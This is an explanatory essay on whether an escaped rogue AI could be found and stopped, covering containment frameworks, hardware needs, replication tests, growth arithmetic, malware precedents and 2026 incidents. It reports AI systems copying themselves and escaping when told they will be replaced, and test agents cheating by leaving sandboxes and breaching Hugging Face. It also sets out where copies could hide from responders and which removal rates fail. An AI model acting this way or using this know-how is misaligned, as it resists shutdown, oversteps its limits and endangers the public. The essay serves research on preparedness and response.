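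The remnant could also grow stronger. Gédéon, replying to Ngo, imagined an AI whose only aim was to copy itself. It might do so little harm that nobody had much reason to find it or fight it properly. Copies that were better at hiding would last longer and leave more descendants. If the copies could also modify themselves, this selection might gradually favour ones that sought more power. She was very unsure about this and could imagine many scenarios in which such an AI stagnated. Ngo considered the general argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans fairly weak.

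Selection needs useful variation, and exact copies of a file don't vary. An AI would have to change its own weights or software without breaking itself, then spread the improved version faster than defenders learned to recognise it. Meanwhile, companies with far more compute would be improving their own models. These obstacles make it less likely that the surviving copies would steadily gain power, but they don't rule it out, especially if defenders lose interest after the first emergency.

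The comparison with insurgents supports both sides. The Taliban lost power in Afghanistan in 2001 and regained it in 2021 after fighting the United States and its allies. They could shelter across the border in Pakistan, as a rogue AI might depend on a country with loose rules about chips. Most insurgencies don't end this way, but the Taliban's return shows that a group can survive for decades as a contained threat and then win when its opponents give up.

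Containment would also be the wrong goal if one surviving copy could do unacceptable damage in a single attack. A society can tolerate a thousand copies that steal credit card numbers, but not even one that could create a pandemic. Failing to find every copy of an AI that dangerous could be catastrophic even if the number of copies never grew.

A participant in the LessWrong debate was only about 60% confident that humanity would respond cautiously, by hunting down and shutting off every autonomous AI. If governments tolerated the first ones because they seemed harmless or because people found them useful, the AIs could become too numerous to control before anyone had seriously tried to stop them. Gédéon thought that cloud companies could already be required to check their customers' identities, and that this would greatly slow the early stages of the AIs' spread.

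### An imagined version

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) tells a story in which weak rogue AIs become a permanent problem and a much stronger one then escapes. It is a variant of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a race to build superintelligence. Ånestrand wrote it to start a debate, and it illustrates the pessimistic view but is not evidence for it.

In the story, somebody publishes the weights of a capable model in mid-2026, and about 100,000 rogue copies are running by November. Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centers, which they decide would cost too much. Instead, they build systems to monitor compute and go after the most harmful copies first. Early in 2027 a better model leaks and replaces most of the existing copies, and the total number of rogue AIs rises to about a million. New rules require cloud companies to check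 their customers thoroughly. The companies object because they make money from the rogue AIs, and many of the AIs get around the checks.

Around 70% of the copies exist to earn money, mostly for the people or companies that launched them, and states launched another 20% for cyberwarfare. Ånestrand counts these as rogue because nobody can control them any longer. But as long as a copy still does what its owner wants and sends them the profits, police could look for the owner by tracing the money, which they couldn't do with an AI that worked only for itself.

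In the scenario, the leading American company's most advanced AI learns in October 2027 that a safer AI will replace it. It escapes, spreads and starts developing an even more capable successor. The United States and China respond by building a superintelligent AI together and replacing hardware to deny the rogue AI compute. The successor has fewer resources than its opponents, but both sides fear mutual destruction, so they negotiate, and the successor receives territory in space.

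The million weaker copies never defeat humanity in this story. They cause crimes, protests and political upheaval, and they push governments to cooperate. But governments can't defeat a single, far more capable system that escapes from a leading company. So even in this pessimistic account, growth in the number of copies isn't enough to turn the modest claim into the strong one. The story's wave of rogue AIs also begins in mid-2026, and no public report of anything on that scale had appeared by early October.

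### What the strong claim needs

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky makes a version of the strong claim that doesn't depend on superintelligence. People usually imagine, he says, an AI that can hack computers across the world, invent cheap and powerful weapons, and hold off on any takeover attempt that humans might detect. He argues that humanity would still have a problem if AIs were only about as capable as people, because of how many there could be and what resources they could control.

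This argument applies better to AIs that companies have already deployed by the million than to AIs that have escaped. If Wijk is right that rogue AIs would get only a small share of the world's chips, they would be heavily outnumbered by AIs that people still controlled. They could outnumber those AIs only by turning many of them against their owners, or by escaping with control of a large part of the world's compute. An escaped AI without either advantage would need to be much more capable than its opponents to win.

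A game in Washington shows how delay could give a rogue AI time to become too hard to stop. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a piece from the newsletter *The Real AI*, gives a first-hand account of the exercise, which was based on *AI 2027* and included AI experts and current and former government officials. The AI went rogue unmistakably, and the players agreed to unplug all the servers internationally. They needed a few months to do it, and they lost. The organisers of such a game decide what the AI can do during those months, so the defeat partly reflects their assumptions. But the shutdown was slow even though the players had clear evidence and international agreement, which real governments might not have.

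Governments may not be able to tell in advance which system would be too capable to stop. Barnett writes that nobody knows what abilities an AI will have before its developer trains it, or how to measure whether it could speed up the development of something catastrophic on its own. A government that waited for proof that an escaped AI could not be stopped could get it only when it was already failing to stop one.

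## The case that the outcome depends on preparation

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments both depend on how quickly people could respond to an escape and how much damage the response would do. Some researchers think the outcome depends on preparation, because governments and companies could change both factors before an escape. The players in the Washington game lost after taking months to unplug the world's servers. A government that already had a list of those servers and the legal power to order a shutdown would presumably need less time.

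A US order in 2026 showed that an unprepared shutdown can cut off more people than intended. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the government told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, because it feared misuse. Anthropic could not tell US users from foreign ones, so it cut off everyone. No AI had escaped, and the shutdown worked, but Anthropic could have obeyed the order without disconnecting Americans if it had already had a way to tell its users apart.

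### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher set out this view as a framework in May 2026. He starts from the strict definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it would be extremely costly, people need a plan for containing the AI, eradicating it and recovering. If it would be impossible, no response plan can help, so people have to identify what makes it impossible beforehand and change that, so that regaining control would be possible, though still extremely costly.

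A rogue AI that controlled large numbers of robots might be impossible to stop. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that need regular cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control, with the check in the hardware so that software can't override it. An AI that seized the robots would lose control of them when the authorisation expired. He also wants large power stations to have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and to require two people to authorise a restart in person. He admits that these ideas need much more technical detail and may achieve little unless countries adopt them widely.

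He then divides the extremely costly incidents by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental one, which doesn't require an escape, people lose control because of how systems interact or how much society depends on them. For instance, agents from different companies might compete for electricity and use it up before anyone could intervene.

For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends graduated escalation. Officials first isolate particular systems, then cut networks, and finally shut down power, with more senior approval at each step. They keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the AI may be adapting to what they do. For accidental incidents, he prefers circuit breakers. If systems reacting to each other caused the problem, disconnecting them should stop it, and operators can then investigate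 and reset. He thinks governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, because other industries already have them. Escalation would need national-security-level authorisation.

The measures also depend on how severe the incident is:

| Class | Restrictions the incident justifies | Escalation (adversarial) | Circuit breakers (accidental) |
|---|---|---|---|
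| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data center | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, counter-AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying compute, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency control of compute |
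| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

A government should move up a class when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the stronger measures would cause. Class 2 could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so only an extremely damaging incident would justify it.

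Gruetzemacher calls the boundaries between the classes grey, and he puts counter-AI in Class 0 in one place and Class 1 in another. His omission of detection and verification is a bigger gap, because responders would have to know whether an incident was adversarial before choosing between escalation and circuit breakers. Agents that keep restarting after operators stop them might be resisting shutdown, or a badly written recovery program might be relaunching them. An operator who wrongly assumed the restarts were accidental would reset the circuit breaker and reconnect the rogue AI.

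### Ending the emergency

Lifting containment is risky because copies of the AI may survive. Those copies may still be running, and they could try to deceive or persuade the people removing them. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" so that technicians can check them before they return to normal use. He would reserve counter-AI mainly for eradication, because it can't quickly cut off a rogue AI's electricity or network connection.

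Containment does more damage the longer eradication takes. Gruetzemacher accepts that people could begin to recover while the AI was contained but not eradicated, though recovery would be harder. He therefore wants societies to prepare to live through a shutdown, prioritizing food, then medicines and power. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it.

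Suppose an unchecked incident would cost $200 billion, and a national network shutdown would certainly stop it but cost $50 billion. Judging by expected cost alone, a government should order the shutdown if it thinks the threat has more than a one-in-four chance of being real. If food stocks and backup communications reduced the cost of the shutdown to $20 billion, that threshold would fall to one in ten. The government could then act earlier and on weaker evidence, but it would also order more shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary.

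Gruetzemacher adds that good preparation might deter an AI from trying to take control. This is more speculative, because the AI would have to know about the preparations, believe that leaders would use them, and expect to lose something by failing. He notes that an AI expecting its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

Gruetzemacher also considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development, but the evidence for this is weak. The 24 experts Romanosky and colleagues surveyed had limited optimism that the legal and policy measures they assessed were feasible. Their answers may not apply to stockpiling food, which is less controversial than regulating AI companies. But Gruetzemacher himself says no state has acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

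### What two other plans would have ready

Somani and colleagues pay more attention to what happens before containment. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write procedures for raising the alarm, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They want governments to agree on criteria for detection, improve the tracking of compute, consider making developers report incidents, and protect employees who speak up. They also say that containment depends on advances in technical AI safety, so some of the measures they want don't exist yet.

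The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a severity scale that could help set thresholds. At Level 5, the highest, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. But a scale is useful only if somebody can tell which level an incident has reached. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado stress that people must agree on what counts as an incident and that the relevant data must reach decision-makers.

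*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three levels of severity. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Most of the work the playbook proposes takes place before an AI is in use. The deployer would consider where the system will operate, which tools it can use and what it may do with them, then remove any access or permission the task doesn't require. For example, an agent that summarises documents doesn't need to open cloud accounts, so a careful company wouldn't give it that ability.

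Stix and colleagues expect competition to erode these limits. Eventually, they argue, society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has or could get everything else it needs to cause loss of control, so a malfunction would be enough. Even if researchers learned to give AI systems exactly the goals people intend, ordinary faults could still occur. Stix and colleagues therefore want monitoring, technical controls and emergency plans to be ready at all times. They don't work out an emergency plan in detail, so the playbook complements Gruetzemacher's framework more than it competes with it.

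They call every deployment in this state "a roll of the dice", but the size of the risk depends on the odds. If each deployment had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing loss of control, the chance of at least one such event in 1,000 deployments would be about 63%. At one in a million, it would be about 0.1%. Their argument is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't establish how urgent the preparation is.

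All three plans rely heavily on developers. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant regulation, only developers are likely to be able to keep an adversarial incident within Class 0. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said it could quickly withdraw a model update worldwide, restrict a model's tools and call on designated response leads. It had already withdrawn an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. This is useful practice, but such measures wouldn't stop copies running on other people's machines.

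Businesses that use AI agents may be less prepared. RAND cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already expanding their use of AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

### One scattered case, with and without preparation

Suppose 50 copies of a moderately capable agent, each with its own copy of the weights, are running on rented and stolen machines, and their number doubles every two days. A cloud company notices strange activity on several accounts.

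Without preparation, the company treats the activity as ordinary fraud, closes the accounts and tells nobody. Other companies do the same. Officials take two weeks to realise that everyone is dealing with the same agent, and by then there are 6,400 copies. The officials argue about who may order a shutdown, then disconnect whole cloud regions, a Class 1 measure. Hospitals and shops lose services they depend on, and after a few days the government gives in to pressure to reconnect the regions. Even if no more copies appear during the argument and the response removes 99% of the 6,400, 64 remain, more than there were at the beginning.

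Preparation could shorten the delay in responding to an escaped AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers of leading AI systems notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate emergency containment if necessary. The delay could be shorter still if cloud companies had the same duty and if officials decided beforehand, as *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* advises, which harms they will accept, what emergency powers they will use and what evidence they will publish.

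By the fourth day there are 200 copies, and the companies know what to look for. They close the accounts involved, isolate individual machines and check them in safe mode before reconnecting them. If this also removes 99% of the copies, two remain. Those two would take ten days to become 64 at the old rate of growth.

The figures are invented, and the whole difference between 200 and 6,400 copies comes from acting ten days sooner. If the number of copies doubled every few hours, both responses would come too late. The prepared response might also cause more disruption than this example suggests, because Gruetzemacher expects incidents that spread beyond one data center to need much broader restrictions. Even the prepared responders haven't found the last two copies, though their preparation has made those copies easier to contain during the search.

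### False alarms and attacks on the circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can do harm by tripping when nothing is wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a switch that trips too readily could disrupt businesses overnight. Even if each circuit breaker had only a one-in-100,000 chance of tripping falsely on any day, 1,000 data centers with one breaker each would have almost four unnecessary shutdowns a year between them.

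Four short interruptions at single data centers would be tolerable, but one false shutdown of a national power grid might not be. Gruetzemacher agrees that automatic circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, but he makes an exception for extreme cases in which people can no longer contain the AI themselves. The best reply to the objection is therefore to automate small, reversible measures and leave the drastic ones to people, although that makes the drastic ones slower.

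An attacker could also target the circuit breaker. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised breaker to disconnect the system by default, so that an AI couldn't keep itself running by disabling the breaker. But criminals and hostile governments could then cause a shutdown by tampering with it. Giving each facility its own breaker would limit the damage from any one attack. Separate breakers wouldn't help much against an AI that knew what would trip them and avoided doing it, which is one reason to keep human investigators and escalation as well.

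### False confidence

Leaders may take more risks if they believe somebody can always stop an AI. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". A plan that looks complete could encourage this belief even if nobody has tried to carry it out.

Planners can reduce this danger by estimating how well a response is likely to work. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010) took methods that engineers use to estimate how often equipment will fail and adapted them to emergency services. They also examined reports on past incidents to see how responses had performed. If a response has five essential steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the whole response succeeds only about 59% of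 the time. An estimate like this could make leaders more cautious. But nobody has a comparable record of AI escapes, so the figures for each step would be largely guesswork.

Exercises can supply some of the missing evidence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. Such a session can show that two ministries each expect the other to act, but not whether a real AI would behave as the organisers imagined.

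### Whether prevention would be a better use of the effort

Preventing an escape avoids damage from both the AI and a shutdown. If an escaped AI would probably be too capable to stop, money spent on the response might achieve nothing, while better security at its developer could still help. The British government made a related argument in September 2026, when it rejected a proposed power to shut down AI in an emergency. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), the government said companies were responsible for developing their products safely, and that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

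Prevention and preparation compete for some of the same people, especially security specialists and AI researchers. But food stocks need warehouses and farmers, and the stocks would also help after an ordinary cyberattack. Limits on what an agent may do make an escape less likely and reduce the harm if one happens. The government's point about other countries also supports preparation. If Britain can't control how foreign companies develop AI, it can't prevent their systems from escaping, and it would still have to deal with any copies that reached British machines.

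## Where an escaped AI could run and whether every copy could be found

Two copies survived the prepared response just described, and whether anyone found them would depend largely on where they were running. Optimists expect an escaped AI to need scarce, expensive machines with known owners, while pessimists reply that it would need only a few of them. Either side can be right, depending on the model's size.

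### The hardware one copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-center chips with the most memory in its generation, holds 141 gigabytes. Seven H200s would be 13 gigabytes short, so the model needs eight, which leaves 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Manufacturers commonly sell such chips in servers of eight, so one copy would fill one server.

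Engineers can also store each weight in half a byte, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The same model would then fit on four H200s.

Many useful models are much smaller. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, list the sizes of the open-weight models that they assessed at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The same arithmetic gives these figures for four of them:

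| Model | Weights | Memory at one byte per weight | H200s at one byte | H200s at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 1,000 billion | 1,000 GB | 8 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 358 billion | 358 GB | 3 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 230 billion | 230 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 | 1 |

These are minimum figures, because a model working on long documents needs more memory than its weights take up, but they are close to the memory used in practice. The largest model that Air and colleagues tested on copying its own weights has 122 billion weights, takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

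AI companies generally don't publish the sizes of their closed models, and the largest may be much bigger than any in the table. A ten-terabyte model would need at least 71 H200s, or nine full servers working together. A system of that size could run unnoticed in fewer places.

A model can also run from a computer's ordinary memory, or be split across several machines connected over the internet, but it will usually be much slower. A copy that took minutes to write a sentence could keep running, but it would struggle to carry out an attack or evade the people looking for it.

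### Who owns the chips

Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

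This concentration would make a search easier. If a large model escaped, the US government could begin by calling five American companies, although some of their data centers are abroad.

But the owner of a chip often doesn't know what is running on it. Four of the five companies rent chips to customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates only who owns chips, not who uses them. An escaped AI's developer would probably be better than a cloud company at recognising it, but developers see only part of the world's computing. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of it.

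The chips outside the five companies could also hold many copies. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips had more computing power than 15 million H100 chips, the predecessors of the H200. If the other owners have 29% of that, they have the equivalent of over four million H100s, enough for hundreds of thousands of copies of the trillion-weight model. Most of these owners are businesses with security staff, so an AI couldn't simply take over all their chips, but it would need only one server that nobody checked to survive.

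Smuggled chips might be the hardest to check, because their owners have a reason to avoid inspection. Epoch cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. A trillion-weight model needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so 100,000 of them could hold about 7,700 copies, even though they would make up less than 1% of the world's AI computing power.

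### Models that fit on a home computer

A search would be much harder if capable models could run on home computers. Using data through August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single high-end gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to do well on particular tests, so the gap in real work may be somewhat longer.

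More recent figures from Epoch AI, covering open-weight models of every size, show that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of overall capability. Many of the best open-weight models need a server, so models that fit on a gaming graphics card are presumably further behind.

Even after a few months, the trillion-weight model would still be too big for a gaming card, so an escaped AI of that size couldn't move to a home computer. It would have to hand its work to a smaller model, or train one to imitate it, which would take additional compute and might not preserve all its abilities. But if the trend continues, in 2027 or soon after a gaming card might run a model with the abilities that required a server in 2026. Responders would then have to search people's homes as well as data centers.

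### Searching data centers and homes

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think shutting down a rogue AI would be "relatively technically straightforward" if it were confined to data centers. They are unsure whether a shutdown would be technically feasible if the AI had spread widely across personal computers. They add that tracking down a rogue AI could be effectively impossible. These judgments appear in an appendix on emergencies in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which is mostly about a planned halt to AI development.

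"Technically" here means that engineers know how to switch a data center off. Whether they have permission and what else would stop working are separate problems. The judgement about data centers also depends on responders knowing which ones to switch off, or being willing to switch off many that aren't running the AI.

Barnett and colleagues suggest several ways to find the machines. Investigators could trace an AI's network address, or look for text it has written by using detection software or watermarks, which are hidden patterns that some developers add to a model's output. But an address may lead only to a machine that relays messages, and a watermark shows where the AI has published something, not where it is running. Neither method would find a dormant copy, because it sends no messages and publishes nothing.

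They would also try to slow the AI's spread. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check more carefully that their customers are real people, and governments could run publicity campaigns to discourage people from cooperating with the AI. These measures would help more against an AI that rents its machines than against one that steals them.

Tools for searching data centers are much further along than tools for monitoring consumer computers. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers. They give their lowest rating, for methods without even a working prototype, to monitoring consumer computers, chips that can securely report their own location, and models that run only on particular hardware. Such models would be a good defence if they could be built, because a stolen copy would be useless on other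 machines.

Copying a model also leaves traces. Somebody could notice a transfer of over a hundred gigabytes, or a chip that suddenly starts working at full capacity. But Air and colleagues point out that AI businesses routinely transfer large models and run them on their own servers, so neither sign would prove much by itself. The same activity would stand out more on a school's or dentist's network.

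Replicas that still depend on a company's closed model are easier to find, because they all leave records with that company.

### How well models copy themselves in tests

The number of copies responders would have to find depends partly on how well a model can copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for RepliBench, a set of tests covering four stages of self-replication: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

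The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and in practice an AI would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. Models were also weaker at the later stages. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and the results were independent, it would pass all four about 13% of the time.

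According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that can't do all the tasks in RepliBench probably can't replicate on its own, but even a model that can do them all might fail at the whole process.

Air and colleagues tested the whole process, from breaking into a machine to starting a working copy on it, and found that models are improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 in 81% in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts. These closed models couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. Among the open-weight models copying themselves, the most successful also reached 33%, with only 27 billion weights and running on a single chip.

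These rates leave out attempts the model refused. The 122-billion-weight model refused 77 of 124 attempts, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. But refusals offer little protection with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

In one demonstration, a model copied itself onto three more machines, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The four machines were on three continents, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the researchers had given each target a suitable chip, a simple security flaw and none of the usual defences, and they told the model where to find it. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable over the internet, are easy enough to break into and have suitable chips, which few servers on the internet do.

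It is less clear whether models would try to copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. But in the tests in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), more than half of the models tried when put under operational pressure, according to Air and colleagues. A rogue population could also start with a person who told a model to replicate and then lost control of it.

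### Growth before a response

Simple arithmetic can show how delays and growth rates affect a search. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how quickly an AI would spread outside a laboratory.

Suppose there are N copies, their number doubles every d days, and nobody responds for T days. When the response begins, there will be

N × 2^(T/d)

copies. If 20 copies spread for ten days, there will be 80 if the number doubles every five days, 640 if it doubles every two days, and 20,480 if it doubles every day. Only the ratio of T to d matters, so an AI that spreads twice as fast has the same effect as a response that takes twice as long to begin.

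An escaped AI could multiply quickly even if most of its attempts to copy itself failed. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and 19% succeed. If every copy keeps trying, the number of copies grows by 19% an hour and doubles about every four hours. With a 6% success rate, it doubles about every twelve hours.

Such growth couldn't last, because the AI would run out of machines. In the tests by Air and colleagues, making one copy took between 30 and 60 minutes. If the number of copies doubled every hour, a single copy would become almost 17 million in a day, which is close to the world's total supply of AI chips, equivalent to perhaps 15 or 20 million H100s. Growth would have to stop much earlier, once the AI had taken the machines it could reach and break into.

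The number of vulnerable machines matters as much as the speed of the response. If only 300 machines have suitable chips and a flaw that the AI can exploit, it could run at most 300 copies on stolen machines, even if the response was slow. Fixing the flaw on half of them in advance would reduce the maximum to 150, however late the escape was detected. But this wouldn't limit the number of copies on rented machines, which depends on the AI's money and the rental companies' identity checks.

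### Removing copies faster than they multiply

Once a response begins, responders have to remove copies faster than the survivors replace them. Suppose they work in rounds, remove a share r of the copies in each, and then the survivors multiply by g before the next round. If there are N copies at the start of a round, there will be

N × (1 − r) × g

at the start of the next. The number falls only if (1 − r) × g is less than 1, which means that r must be greater than 1 − 1/g. If the survivors double between rounds, responders have to remove more than half of the copies each time. If the survivors quadruple, responders have to remove more than 75%, and if they multiply by ten, more than 90%.

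For the 640 copies whose number doubled every two days, g is 4 if each round lasts four days. If responders remove 70% of the copies per round, there will be 768 at the start of the next round, and the number will keep growing. If they remove 80%, the number will fall, but they will need 29 rounds, or almost four months, to bring it below one. If they remove 95%, they will need only five rounds, or 20 days, which is over three months less.

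This calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. In practice, responders will find the easy ones first. Suppose that 600 of the 640 copies run at large cloud companies, where responders remove 95% per round, and 40 run on neglected machines, where they remove only 70%. Suppose also that copies spread only to machines like their own. In the first round, responders remove 93% of the copies, far above the 75% they seem to need. Over the first three rounds, the total falls from 640 to 168, 82 and then 74. It then rises to 84 and 100, because the copies on neglected machines have been increasing the whole time.

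For the first three rounds, responders who looked only at the total would think they were winning. Responders have to exceed the threshold in every kind of place where copies can keep spreading, including home computers and countries that won't cooperate. Otherwise, copies may keep spreading even after they've been cleared from the big data centers.

### What happened with Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Emotet

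Security teams have removed self-spreading software from large numbers of machines before, and the results suggest that containment is much easier than eradication.

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Estimates of the number of infected machines ranged from several million to 15 million. Infected computers looked for instructions at internet addresses that changed every day, so security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a group to block those addresses. The group largely prevented the worm's creators from using the infected machines.

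Removing Conficker from the machines took much longer. In 2015, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after the group had cut off the worm's instructions. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. If nine million machines were infected at the start, the number halved only about every two years.

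The malware GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal banking details, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers when police and security companies acted against it in June 2014. The infected machines passed instructions to each other instead of depending on one central server, which made the network harder to disrupt, but investigators redirected the machines to their own server. About six weeks later, the US Justice Department said that nearly all the active machines were free of the criminals' control, but that the number of infected machines had fallen by 31%. Around the same time, researchers discovered a new version.

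The malware Emotet infected over 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the Justice Department. Police seized its servers that January and used them to send infected computers an update that removed Emotet in April. This is about as close as anyone has come to eradicating a large botnet, a network of infected computers under common control. But that November, Emotet's operators began rebuilding it through computers infected with another piece of malware.

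In all three cases, defenders disrupted the criminals' control of the infected computers much faster than owners cleaned them up. The defenders didn't need to find every computer first, because they could exploit the malware's reliance on outside instructions. Computers that stayed infected were mostly harmless unless somebody regained control of them.

### Where the comparison with malware fails

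A large AI model would have far fewer places to hide than Conficker had. Conficker was small enough to spread almost unnoticed and could run on any of millions of ordinary computers whose owners hadn't installed an update. A trillion-weight model would need hardware such as eight H200 GPUs, which few owners would neglect, so copies are unlikely to linger on many machines as Conficker's did.

But defenders would lose their biggest advantage against malware, which is its dependence on outside instructions. An AI copy with its own weights can decide what to do by itself, so cutting it off from other copies wouldn't make it harmless. Police also couldn't send it an update to remove itself unless its developer had built in a way to do so and the AI had left it in place. Responders would have to deal with each machine individually, which took years with Conficker.

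A capable AI might also adapt by looking for new flaws on its own after defenders had fixed the old ones, whereas Conficker's creators had to write and release a new version to change its behavior. That could raise g in the middle of a clean-up, so that removing 80% of the copies per round would be enough in the first week but not in the third. But every new attempt to break into a machine would give defenders another chance to notice the AI.

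Eradicating a rogue AI might at least be more lasting than taking down a botnet. The criminals behind GameOver Zeus and Emotet could rebuild them, but a rogue AI would be gone once responders had removed every copy, as long as nobody else had the weights.

For a model that needs a full server, the scarcity of hardware probably matters more than these disadvantages, at least while most such servers belong to companies that would cooperate. A model that fits on a gaming card could hide on the same neglected home computers where Conficker survived, and it wouldn't need instructions from anyone. If it were also good at breaking into ordinary computers, responders would probably do worse than they did against Conficker.

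## How soon an escape would be noticed and stopped

An escaped AI that nobody notices can keep copying itself until it runs out of machines. Nobody had real figures for how long people would take to notice until 2026, when incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic provided some, and most of the delays were long.

In all of these incidents, the models ran on their developers' own systems, so the developers could stop them by ending the run. The incidents come close to escapes only because the models acted on other organisations' computers, which the developers couldn't switch off. They are therefore evidence of slow detection, but not of an AI surviving after an escape.

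| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Delay before the developer noticed | When others learned of it | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI on July 19–20 | 8–9 days | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | OpenAI shut the models down between July 19 and 29 |
| OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, by August | Up to 6–11 weeks | September 10 (Australian government) | Unclear |
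| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, between July 21 and 30 | 12–17 weeks for the earliest | July 30 | The runs had already ended |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic, in August | 6–8 months | September | The run had already ended |
| OpenAI's agent gets around internet restrictions | September 20 | OpenAI, by September 25 | 5 days at most | By September 25 | OpenAI stopped the run by September 25 |

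The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also shows a delay between discovery and warning. The Australian government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI did. Until an organisation knows about an intrusion, it can't check its machines for anything the agents left behind.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used a shared software service to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers.

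OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

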